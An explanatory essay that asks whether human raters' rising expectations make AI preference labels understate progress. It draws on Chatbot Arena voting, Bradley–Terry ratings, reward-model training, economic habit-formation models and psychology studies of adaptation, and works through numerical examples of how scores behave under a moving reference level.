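# Do human raters' standards rise as AI models improve, and do preference labels lag as a result?

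## How people judge AI models, and what it would mean for their labels to lag

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do many tasks that have no answer key. A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but it cannot look up which of two letters of condolence is kinder, so developers ask people to judge. A person who judges model outputs is a *rater*, and a *preference label* is the record of one such judgement.

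Developers use preference labels to rank models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements guide the later stages of training. The same label can serve both purposes. For example, Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, ranks models by visitors' votes and shares some of their feedback with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

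In both uses, people read a low mark as information about the model, but it might instead reflect the rater. Someone who has spent a year with a very good assistant may be disappointed by an answer that would once have delighted them. Economists study this as habit formation, in which past consumption raises what it takes to satisfy a person. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that votes on unchanged chatbots grew harsher between 2023 and 2024. The question is whether raters' standards rise as models improve, and whether preference labels lag behind the improvement as a result. "Lag" can mean more than one thing here, and to tell the meanings apart, readers need to know where labels come from and what developers do with them.

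### Who the raters are

Many raters are unpaid volunteers, including those who vote on Arena. The site began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month. LMArena presents the use of volunteers as a strength because people vote out of interest, on their own prompts, and some are specialists whom a labelling firm could not hire. Other sites have copied the format for narrower work. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data-analysis reports and lists earlier adaptations for code completion and for questions about scientific literature.

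Paid raters, unlike visitors to Arena, have a written standard to apply and a customer who may object to the results. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a smaller contract with a labelling vendor, worth about half a million dollars. Before labelling starts, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away more of those batches than of the later ones.

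Subject experts form a smaller group. They can be volunteers, as LMArena points out, but companies also hire them for particular jobs. For example, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had professional translators check 2,000 passages machine-translated from English into Hindi for *StalePO*. The translators passed or failed each passage on each of seven points, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to the company's style.

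What is true of one of these groups may not be true of the others. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists the difference between paid and volunteer labels among the field's open questions, along with whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Developers also use AI models as judges, and nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models' training data is split between human and AI judgements.

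### How a vote works on Chatbot Arena

A visitor types their own prompt. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, the visitor could vote for either answer, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it draws new models for the next round. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in November 2026, describes the same sequence of prompt, blind pair, vote and reveal.

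The anonymity keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Visitors can also compare models they choose by name, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count toward the official rankings.

In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reason that it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. The site therefore asks for comparisons, even though a score from 1 to 10 would seem to carry more information. Two visitors might score the same answer 7 and 5 because one is stricter, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better. The same argument applies just as well to one person whose standard in 2026 differs from the one they had in 2023.

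### Absolute and comparative judgements

Labels come in more forms than Arena's buttons, and they differ in what the rater has to supply.

| Form of label | What the rater does | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Picks the better of two answers, or declares a tie | Comparative |
| Graded choice | Picks the better answer and marks how much better it is | Comparative |
| Score | Gives one answer a mark, for instance from 1 to 5 | Absolute |
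| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one answer | Absolute |
| Checklist | Passes or fails one answer on each of several points | Absolute |
| "Both are bad" | Rejects both answers in a pair | Absolute, inside a comparison |

In a *comparative judgement*, the rater sees two outputs together and decides which is better, so everything they need is on the screen. In an *absolute judgement*, the rater decides whether an output is good enough, or scores it on a scale, without another output to compare it with. The standard then comes from the rater's memory of other answers and other chatbots, and from their general sense of what such a system should be able to do by now.

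The "both are bad" button is unusual because raters see two answers but don't judge which is better. LMArena describes it as the choice for when "both responses aren't up to your standards". Chen and colleagues treat it as a threshold. Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 5 on some private scale of quality. A rater who will accept anything above 4 votes for the first answer, while a rater who insists on 7 votes "both are bad". The two raters agree on the quality and order of the answers but give different labels.

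Many systems mix the two kinds of judgement in this way. In one NVIDIA tool for comparing models, annotators choose among five options, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, or they can instead mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. According to Lambert, developers usually train on relative choices and keep any scores they collect as supplementary information.

### From votes to a ranking

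The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why that fails: a model that meets only weak opponents collects easy wins. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Each AI model gets one number, its rating *r*, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

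P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A computer fits the ratings by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 75 of 100. Odds of three to one correspond to a rating gap of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so if C is rated 0, B is rated 1.1 and A is rated 2.2. The formula then predicts that A would beat C at odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them. Published ratings often use the Elo scale from chess, which rescales these numbers so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

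The prediction about A and C assumes that a chain of comparisons connects all the models and that the conditions of judging stay the same, two requirements that Singh and colleagues stress. If visitors compared A with B on poems and B with C on computer code, the nine-to-one figure would mean very little.

More important for the question of rising standards, the formula uses only the gap between two models' ratings. Adding 5 to every rating leaves every predicted vote the same, which is why Chiang and colleagues can fix one model at zero and measure the rest from there. A group of terrible models and a group of excellent ones could have identical ratings if the gaps within each group matched. The ratings also need not reflect a voter's dissatisfaction with both models. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as an ordinary tie.

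### From votes to a reward model

Training a chatbot by trial and error takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers first build a *reward model*, which learns from preference labels to predict how highly people would judge an output. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of openly released chatbots, describes the procedure. An annotator writes a prompt, reads answers from two variants of the chatbot, chooses one, and marks the choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model takes the prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one.

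Reward models also use the Bradley–Terry formula, but to compare two answers instead of two models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from the same formula, so the method is still in use. Training tries to minimize a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice.

Say a rater prefers answer X to answer Y, but an untrained reward model scores X at 0.2 and Y at 0.5. The formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of 43%, for a penalty of 0.85. Training raises X's score relative to Y's. If the scores reach 1.0 and −0.5, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty drops to 0.20. Meta also required a wider gap between the scores when the annotator had called one answer significantly better.

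Scores of 11.0 and 9.5 would have produced the same penalty as 1.0 and −0.5. A choice between two answers shows which one should score higher but not whether either is good, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer can be the less bad of two wrong ones. Once the reward model is in use, it scores answers one at a time, so its output looks like an absolute judgement. But if developers trained it only on choices between answers to the same prompt, its zero point has no meaning.

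### What "lag" could mean

Someone who complains that preference labels lag behind improvement may have any of three things in mind.

One is that scores understate progress because raters' expectations rise along with it. Suppose raters gave the typical chatbot 4 out of 5 in 2023 and give its far better successor the same score today. Each score may accurately reflect how satisfied the rater was, but a plot of the scores over time will be flat, and someone looking at it may conclude that nothing has improved.

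A second possibility is that raters keep choosing the familiar kind of answer after a better kind appears. People who have come to like long replies full of headings might vote against a short, direct one that would serve them better, at least until they get used to it. This requires tastes to change slowly, whereas under-reported progress requires expectations to rise quickly. The two would also affect different labels. A higher bar affects scores and "both are bad" votes, while a taste for the familiar can tip a choice between two answers, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

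The remaining possibility is that stored labels were made for the output of older models. Dhaipule and colleagues call this the stale preference problem. They study corrections that human editors made to the output of earlier translation systems. They define such data as stale for a newer system if, in a non-negligible share of cases, the corrected text is better than the new system's output on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the rest. The newer system could still learn from the old corrections, about style for example, but it would get worse if it imitated them in every respect.

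Chatbot developers run into a version of this whenever they retrain. Meta's team gathered new labels on the latest version of *Llama 2* before each round of tuning, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it learned from. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models already in public use, names each reward model after the date of its newest batch of labels. Leaderboards can also become outdated. Singh and colleagues point out that when a model leaves Arena, its old votes stay in the calculation while visitors' prompts keep changing.

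Under-reported progress and attachment to the familiar are claims about raters, while staleness is a claim about data and could be severe even if no rater's mind changed. Staleness also differs from the delay while votes come in, which Arena tried to bridge in July 2026 by adding automatic scores for new models. One way to tell risen standards from stale data is to show today's raters the old outputs again. They should give lower marks than the original raters did if standards have risen, and similar marks if only the data is out of date. New labels on the current model fix staleness but not under-reported progress, because the people who supply them apply the higher standard.

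## Habit formation in the economics of consumption

Since at least 1970, economists have modeled household spending with equations in which people's standards change with experience. In these models of *habit formation*, past consumption raises the standard, or *reference level*, so a given amount satisfies less. For example, a family that moves from a small flat to a large one enjoys the extra room at first, then gets used to it.

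In ordinary speech, a habit is a routine, such as buying coffee on the way to work. Econ-ARK's *Consumption Models with Habit Formation*, a set of teaching notes by economists at Johns Hopkins University, distinguishes this from the economic meaning. A person can have strong habits in the economic sense without ever doing the same thing twice. Addiction is closer to the economic meaning, since an addict also needs more to get the same effect, but habit formation applies to all spending and doesn't require craving or a loss of control.

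Habit formation also differs from desensitization. Zhou (2020), in *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, points out that a desensitized person responds less to small changes, whereas habit formation makes people respond more. Suppose two people each spend $5,000 a month, but one is used to spending $4,000 and the other $8,000. The second person is less satisfied and values an extra $100 more.

### How the reference level moves

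The usual rule for updating the reference level is

h(t+1) = h(t) + λ(c(t) − h(t))

Here c(t) is consumption in period t, h(t) is the reference level in that period, and λ, the adjustment rate, is the share of the gap between them that closes each period. Suppose someone has long spent 100 a month and moves permanently to 200. If λ is 0.5, their reference level goes from 100 to 150, then 175, then 187.5. If λ is 1, the reference level equals last period's consumption, a simplification many studies use. If λ is 0, the reference level stays at 100.

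Applying the rule repeatedly makes the reference level h a weighted average of all the person's past consumption. With λ at 0.5, the last period has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The reference level falls after a spell of low consumption at the same rate as it rises after a spell of high consumption.

### Subtracting the reference level or dividing by it

A model also needs a formula for how the reference level affects satisfaction. The *additive* form, which Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, made prominent, is

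u(c − αh)

where u is a function that rises with whatever is inside the brackets, and α is habit strength. If α is 0, only consumption matters. If α is 1, only the gap between consumption and the reference level matters.

The alternative *ratio* form divides consumption by habit, and a common version is u(c/h^α). Abel introduced a utility function of this type, also in 1990, and Carroll studied how to solve such models in a 2000 paper on "multiplicative" habits.

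The table shows what happens inside the brackets when a person whose consumption and reference level are both 100 doubles their consumption for good.

| Form | Before | Just after doubling | Once the reference level reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, α = 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Additive, α = 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ratio, α = 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Ratio, α = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rows are in different units, so values can be compared only within a row. When α is 1, doubling consumption has no lasting effect in both forms. In the additive form, habit eventually removes the share α of the initial gain, which is 50 out of 100 when α is 0.5. In the ratio form, doubling consumption eventually multiplies the starting number by 2^(1−α), which is 1.41 when α is 0.5 but only 1.07 when α is 0.9.

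The forms also differ in whether spending can fall below αh. Economists who use the additive form often assume that satisfaction drops without limit as c approaches αh. A consumer with such preferences will never let spending fall below that line, and must start out rich enough to stay above it. Economists call such a habit "addictive". The ratio form has no such floor, as Angoshtari, Yu and Yuan (2024) explain in *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation*. Their version adds loss aversion, so a shortfall reduces satisfaction more than an equal gain increases it.

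A model of raters has to allow for answers that fall below the rater's standard, because a rater doesn't choose the quality of the next answer and it may be very bad. This rules out the "addictive" version, but subtraction still works without a floor if u is defined for negative numbers.

### Whose consumption, and which part of it

With an *internal* habit, the reference level comes from the person's own past. With an *external* habit, it comes from what other people have consumed, which economists call catching up with the Joneses. Campbell, in *Notes on Exotic Utility Functions*, shows how Abel's function covers both cases. The quantity that divides consumption is

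(own past consumption^D × average past consumption^(1−D))^α

Setting D to 1 makes the habit internal, and setting it to 0 makes it external. If α is 0, neither has any effect.

If raters' habits are internal, only those who have used better chatbots become stricter, so a company could restore the old standard by hiring people who haven't used them. If the habits are external, those recruits would be stricter too, because they would have seen what their friends' chatbots can do.

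Another variant, in *Optimal Consumption with Reference to Past Spending Maximum* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2020), replaces the weighted average of past spending with the highest level the person has ever reached. It is motivated by the idea that a big purchase, such as a house, can permanently raise someone's standard of living. Suppose a person who spends 100 a year spends 200 for one year, then goes back to 100. With an averaging rule and λ at 0.67, their reference level rises to 167, then falls to 122 and 107 over the next two years. With the maximum rule, it stays at 200. If raters' standards work like this, one brilliant answer could raise them permanently, and a period with a worse model would not lower them.

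### What the models were built to explain

Economists did not develop these models to predict how people fill in rating forms. One of their targets was the smoothness of national consumption, which responds to economic news more gradually than simpler theories imply. A person who knows that spending more today will make tomorrow's spending less satisfying has a reason to raise it in steps. For the additive form with λ at 1, Econ-ARK derives an approximate rule:

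growth in consumption next period ≈ a constant + α × growth this period

If α is 0.6 and consumption grew by 5% this year, habit adds 3 percentage points to next year's growth. Researchers can also estimate α by measuring how strongly growth in one period carries over to the next. Many published estimates of habit strength come from calculations of this kind.

Economists also used habit to explain the equity premium puzzle. Shares have historically earned much more than safe assets, and the risk to people's consumption seems too small to justify the difference. Habit makes small risks matter more. Suppose consumption and the reference level are both 100 and α is 0.8, so the number inside the additive formula is 100 − 80 = 20. A 5% fall in consumption reduces that number to 15, a loss of a quarter. People this sensitive would demand a large reward for holding shares, even though their consumption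 barely fluctuates. Constantinides showed that this effect could resolve the puzzle, and *By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1995) later reproduced much of the history of stock prices from consumption data alone.

Neither success required anyone to measure satisfaction. In *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, Rozen (2010) asked a related question about what a person's choices would have to look like for the additive model to describe them. Rozen answered with axioms, conditions on choices that an observer could in principle check. The central idea, weaning by compensation, is that someone with a high reference level would choose as if they had a low one if they were given a particular stream of extra consumption.

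In the notation used here, suppose α is 0.5, λ is 0.67, and a person's reference level is 200 instead of 100. They need an extra 50 of consumption in the first year to offset the difference. That extra consumption also strengthens the habit, so the difference in reference levels shrinks by only about a third a year, and they need about 33 extra in the second year and 22 in the third. In a working-paper version, Rozen also distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. The axioms make the model testable, but they don't show that people satisfy it or how large α is.

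### How strong are habits?

In *Habit formation in consumption*, Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017) collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 published studies. The mean was 0.4, but estimates from studies of whole economies (macro data) averaged 0.6, while those from studies of individual households (micro data) averaged 0.1. The difference was still 0.5 after they accounted for 30 other features of the studies, such as the country and estimation method.

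*Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, used 567 estimates from 69 studies and broke them down further. In household data, the mean was 0.03 for internal habits and 0.40 for external ones. In national data, the means were 0.46 and 0.71. The mean of 0.03, from 154 estimates, is a problem for applying the model to raters, because internal habits, in which people get used to their own past consumption, are the closest parallel to raters getting used to good answers.

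The 0.03 figure may be unreliable because household surveys often cover short periods and only part of spending, typically food. Durable goods can also hide habits. Someone who buys shoes this month probably won't buy any next month, so their spending falls after a rise, the opposite of the pattern researchers look for. Consistent with this, Havránek and colleagues found that estimates from monthly data were lower by about 0.3.

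The national figures, by contrast, could overstate the strength of habits. If households are slow to notice that their prospects have changed, total spending will adjust gradually even when nobody has a habit. National averages also hide differences between households.

Better household data may narrow the gap. Ravina (2019), in *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, used the accounts of US credit-card holders to estimate an internal habit strength of 0.503 and an effect of 0.290 from a reference group's spending. The habit estimate is far above 0.03, but this is one study against many.

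### Asking people directly

Zhou instead asked people to compare imaginary lives. He surveyed 359 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and surveyed 139 of them again 20 days later. They saw graphs of monthly spending in parallel universes that were otherwise identical, and chose the universe in which they would feel better from now on. Zhou told them the survey was about spending, without mentioning habits.

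In the simplest question, the universes differed only in past spending. The average respondent chose the universe with the lowest past spending. This is the basic prediction of habit formation, since lower past spending makes the same future spending feel better.

To measure λ, Zhou asked respondents to compare a modest but lasting rise in past spending with a larger, more recent one. In one hypothetical history, you have always spent $2,000 a month more than a baseline of $5,000. In the other, you spent $4,000 a month more than the baseline, but only during the past year. The first history raises your reference level by $2,000, and the second raises it by $4,000 times the share of the gap that closes in a year. If you expect to feel better after the first history, that share must be more than half. Follow-up questions then narrowed the range.

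The estimates were:

- The reference level closes about 67% of the gap in a year (95% interval 59% to 73%), or half of it in roughly eight months.
- Other people's past spending accounts for about 18% of the reference level (9% to 27%), and the person's own for the rest.
- Habit eventually removes about 60% of the satisfaction from a lasting rise in spending.

The survey was also evidence against both standard formulas. In the additive form, offsetting a one-unit rise in the reference level always takes α extra units of consumption, however rich the person is. In the ratio form, offsetting a 1% rise always takes α% more consumption. Zhou derived four test statistics, two for each form, that should equal 1 if the formulas are right. The estimates ranged from −0.25 to 0.52, and the 99% intervals all excluded 1. Zhou concludes that habits are real but that economists have used the wrong formulas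 for them.

The respondents were judging hypothetical lives, and people may be poor judges of how quickly they would adapt. In a quiz on the rules at the end of the survey, 132 of the 359 respondents made at least one mistake, but excluding them hardly changed the results. The survey is still the most relevant economic evidence here because respondents judged how they would feel, so researchers did not have to infer it from what they bought.

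### What can be borrowed

The economic literature does not provide a single value of α to use in a model of raters. In the additive form, habit eventually removes a tenth of an initial gain if α is set to the average estimate from household data, and six tenths if it is set to the average from national data. Someone studying preference labels could therefore reach almost any conclusion by choosing which studies to cite.

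Evidence on reported satisfaction supports the higher figure. Zhou cites an earlier estimate that about 60% of the effect of income on happiness fades with time, and a review that estimates the adjustment takes about two years. A rater's score is more like a report of happiness than a record of grocery spending. But judging whether a summary is accurate is still very different from reporting satisfaction with one's income, and a written standard might keep the rater's judgements of accuracy from shifting.

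The adjustment rate is just as uncertain. In Campbell and Cochrane's calibration, the reference level closes only 11% of the gap in a year, so closing half of it takes nearly six years. When Zhou put the survey's 67% into their model, it predicted that shares would beat safe assets by about 44% a year. The actual figure is less than 7%. Years may also be the wrong unit for raters, since a professional who reads 200 answers a day could adapt in a week to a change that an occasional user takes months to notice.

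The structure that does carry over is a reference level that follows experience and a judgement that depends partly on the distance from it. For AI models, the additive form, c − αh, is a more sensible first approximation than the ratio form, c/h, even though it failed Zhou's tests. Dividing by the reference level makes sense only if quality has a true zero, as money does. Bradley–Terry ratings have none, and moving their zero point would change c/h arbitrarily but only shift c − αh by the same constant for every model.

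### Related ideas in psychology

Psychologists have several theories of moving standards, and the theories disagree about what moves them.

In adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed from the 1940s, the reference is a neutral point that averages the stimuli a person is judging, the background, and the traces of past experience. People will call a 200-gram weight heavy after lifting 100-gram weights and light after lifting 400-gram weights. Because the average includes current stimuli as well as past experience, the reference can shift within minutes when those stimuli change. Range-frequency theory, a later rival, replaces the average with an item's position between the extremes and its rank among the others.

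Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's idea to happiness in 1971 and coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill". In their account, the reference is the level of good fortune a person is used to, so improvements in circumstances bring only temporary pleasure. A 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people. The winners were not significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in everyday events such as eating breakfast. The study is weak evidence of full adaptation because it was small and took no measurements before the wins. Later research that followed people for years found lasting drops in life satisfaction after unemployment and disability, so the α in habit models seems to be below 1.

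Zhou uses a similar image for the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time, while decades of growth seem to leave average happiness about the same. A person runs up a down escalator that gradually speeds up until it matches their pace. They rise at first, then stay level, and sink if they slow down. In Zhou's simulations, habit was strong enough to produce the paradox only when combined with a peer effect, meaning dissatisfaction at what other people have now.

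Expectation-confirmation theory comes from marketing research, particularly a 1980 paper by Richard Oliver. It holds that customers' satisfaction depends on whether a product turns out better or worse than they expected before using it. Past use shapes those expectations, but so do advertising and friends. In 2001, Anol Bhattacherjee used a survey of online-banking customers to extend the theory to why people keep using software or give it up. In Oliver's account, unlike in habit models, high expectations also raise satisfaction directly, because people's judgements drift towards what they expected. Publicity for a new chatbot could therefore make its users more generous or more disappointed, depending on which effect is stronger.

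In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which people judge outcomes against their expectations. The reference is the set of outcomes a person recently thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed, and people form these beliefs rationally. Suppose an employee has always earned $50,000, firmly expects a rise to $60,000, and gets $55,000. This is a $5,000 gain relative to an internal habit but a $5,000 loss relative to the expectation, and loss aversion makes that loss hurt more than an equal gain would please.

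For raters, habit and expectation differ partly in timing. An internal habit needs exposure, so a rater's standard should rise only after they have used better models. An expectation can change when a new model launches, before the rater has read any of its answers. It can also depend on which model the rater believes they are judging, and be lower for a small, cheap model than for a famous one. Arena's visitors vote without knowing which models they are judging, so they have to rely on what they expect of chatbots in general.

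## What a rising reference level does to scores of single answers

Chen and colleagues describe a standard that rises with experience of better AI, but they give no equation for how it moves. Economists' equations for habit formation can supply one if we replace consumption with the quality of the answers a rater sees. The predictions below are therefore extrapolated from models of spending, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

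Let q be the quality of the answers a rater meets in a given month, and h the rater's reference level. The score depends on

q − αh

and the reference level follows the same rule as before:

h(t+1) = h(t) + λ(q(t) − h(t))

How the rater converts q − αh into marks out of 5 matters little, as long as the same value always earns the same mark. In the simplest case, α = 1, the mark depends only on the gap between quality and the reference level.

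### Steady progress, flat scores

Suppose quality rises by g points a month. Each month the gap shrinks by the share λ, as the rater gets used to what they have seen, and grows by g, as better answers arrive:

next month's gap = (1 − λ) × this month's gap + g

The gap stops changing when the loss equals the gain, which happens at

gap = g/λ

If quality rises by 2 points a month (g = 2) and the reference level closes 20% of the gap between them each month (λ = 0.2), the gap settles at 10 points. In a month when quality is 100, the reference level is 90, and a month later they are 102 and 92. Quality rises by 24 points a year, but the score stays the same because the gap does.

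The reference level also trails quality by a fixed time. Quality takes five months to rise by 10 points, so the rater judges today's answers by the standard of five months ago. In general, the lag is 1/λ months, however fast quality is rising. This is also the average age of the answers that make up h, since h is a weighted average of past quality.

Forecasters call the same rule simple exponential smoothing. Each new forecast is the old one plus a fraction of its error. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, explains that forecasts that average past data lag behind a trend by the average age of the data. Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, notes that a smaller smoothing rate gives a longer lag.

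Raters who adapt slowly give higher scores because the models exceed their expectations by more. With g still at 2, a rater with λ = 1 catches up every month and has a gap of 2, while a rater with λ = 0.1 has a gap of 20.

### Faster, slower and halted progress

The table starts from the steady gap of 10 and shows how a change in the pace of progress affects the score. The last row is for a *frozen model*, a version that does not change, scored by someone who otherwise uses the latest models.

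| Months after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at 2 a month | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Progress doubles to 4 a month | 10 | 12 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Progress halves to 1 a month | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Progress stops | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Frozen model, others gain 2 a month | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Keeps falling |

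If progress stops, the score halves in about three months, even though the answers are no worse. If progress only slows, scores fall while the models keep improving every month, just as the runner on Zhou's escalator sinks after slowing down.

When α is 1, the score depends only on how much quality has improved, not on its level. The score equals this month's improvement, plus 0.8 times last month's, plus 0.64 times the one before, and so on, so an improvement made a year ago has a weight of about 7%. Models with qualities of 100 and 1,000 would get the same score if they had improved by the same amounts in recent months.

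Scores of a new technology would also follow a misleading curve. Suppose quality has been constant for years, so the gap is zero, and quality then begins rising by 2 a month. The score is 2, 3.6 and 4.9 in the first three months, reaches about 9 after ten months, and then barely rises. Anyone plotting it would think progress had been rapid at first and then stalled.

### Models that stand still

In this example, a frozen model loses 2 points a month because its quality is constant while the rater's reference level rises by 2. If all models stopped improving, the frozen model would lose the same amount in the first month, but the decline would gradually stop as the reference level caught up. Here the reference level keeps rising because other models keep improving.

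By the sixth month, the frozen model is worse than the rater expects. Loss aversion would then make its score fall faster. If shortfalls count double, the score falls 4 points a month from then on.

Once the gap is steady, the monthly loss is αg, so it depends on how fast the other models improve and not on λ. Chen and colleagues similarly predict that, for products of all kinds, ratings of an unchanged product will fall fastest where the rest of its category is improving fastest. Because of this loss, the same score means different things in different years, which matters to developers who pool old and new scores for training.

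### When habit is only partial

If α is below 1, some of the credit for progress is permanent. Under steady progress the score is

(1 − α)q + αg/λ

The first part grows with quality and the second is constant, so scores rise by (1 − α)g a month. Zhou's estimate that habit eventually removes about 60% of a gain suggests an α of roughly 0.6. If quality rises by 2 points a month, the latest models' scores would then rise by 0.8 a month, and a frozen model's scores would fall by 1.2.

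The difference between those two scores widens by 2 points a month, equal to the rate of progress, for any α, because the rater subtracts the same αh from both. Comparing scores given to old and new models on the same day can therefore show progress that would not appear in a single model's scores over time.

The flat line at α = 1 is less robust because it depends on subtracting the reference level from quality. If raters divided quality by the reference level instead, a quality of 50 against a reference level of 40 would score 1.25, and a later quality of 100 against 90 would score 1.11, so scores would drift down under the same steady progress. Zhou's tests rejected both formulas for spending, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact shape of the line, but both formulas imply that scores understate progress.

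### Credit comes first and then fades

Suppose quality has been 50 for a long time and a new model raises it permanently to 60. With α at 0.6, the score jumps from 20 to 30 on the first day, then falls towards 24 as the reference level catches up. The rater initially gives credit for the full 10-point improvement, but eventually for only about 4 points of it.

Slow recognition would have the opposite effect, since raters who needed time to appreciate a better model would start with scores near 20 and give higher ones later. A developer could therefore distinguish a rising reference level from slow recognition by collecting scores for several months after a release and checking whether they fall or rise.

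Habit formation therefore implies only one of the three possible meanings of "lag", under-reported progress. The lag is in the rater's reference level. The equations don't imply that raters keep preferring a familiar style of answer or that old labels are a poor guide to new models' output.

Outside AI, a housing experiment found large gains in satisfaction that later shrank. The charity TECHO supplied small prefabricated houses to slum families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, choosing the families by lottery. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) compared winners with losers in 74 settlements. In settlements where the winners had received their houses an average of 16 months earlier, they were much more satisfied than the losers. Where they had received them 24 months earlier, the gain in satisfaction with quality of life was 60% smaller, and the gains in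 satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain were 41% to 55% smaller. The winners were still more satisfied than the losers, so α seems to be below 1 here too.

The lottery did not decide which settlements got their houses first, but the two groups had looked alike beforehand. The timing of the fading is a bigger problem for the model. With a constant λ, most of the fading should happen early, yet satisfaction with quality of life fell steeply between months 16 and 24. Extending that decline back to the start implies an initial gain of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Perhaps this happened because the researchers counted people as either satisfied or not, and someone's enthusiasm can fade for a long time before their answer changes.

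An experiment with chatbots comes closer to the rater's situation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to befriend the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version. They asked participants to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rate it out of 100 after each conversation.

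Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Habit formation predicts both changes, since people come to expect the level of warmth they usually get. Boredom with the study would explain only the fall in ratings of the warm versions.

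### How long the trail might be

Zhou estimates that the reference level closes about 67% of the gap in a year, which implies a λ of about 0.09 a month. A rater who adapted at that rate would be about 11 months behind. If quality rose by 2 a month, the steady gap would be about 22. If progress then stopped, the score would take nearly eight months to halve. A new technology's scores would take about two years to get within a tenth of their plateau.

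But Zhou's figure is for spending, and the results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that expectations of chatbots can change much faster. An advantage that shrinks by 62% between the first session and the twentieth loses about 5% of what remains each session. If part of the advantage is permanent, the rest shrinks faster than that. Participants adapted about as much in four weeks of short conversations as Zhou's respondents expected to adapt in a year of spending.

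If λ were that high for quality in general, raters would trail the models by only a month or so, and scores would reflect little beyond the latest release. But it is very uncertain whether λ is that high, because the participants were getting used to a chatbot's manner, and they might take longer to get used to a more capable chatbot.

### Does a rater consume answers?

Unlike raters, consumers in the economic models enjoy what they consume and choose how much to consume. Econ-ARK shows that consumers who foresee their own habits save more, but the results above don't depend on any such choice. They use only the updating rule and the subtraction, so they would hold even for someone who never thought about the future.

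The lack of enjoyment could matter more. The families in the housing experiment lived in their houses, and a person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter then sends it, but a paid rater may read a recipe they will never cook. Such a rater's standard may depend on the answers they read at work, the ones they rely on at home, or both. Habit models can't be used to distinguish these possibilities because in them people want everything they consume.

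### Is quality one number?

The equations treat quality as a single quantity, but an answer can be good in one respect and bad in another, such as accurate but dull. A rater could have a separate reference level for each aspect, with its own λ and α, and the overall score would then depend on which aspects had improved recently.

Kirk and colleagues found some evidence for this. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the four weeks, while the difference in engagingness ratings shrank. The researchers conclude that people got used to the warm versions' pleasantness, and that their judgements of usefulness stayed the same.

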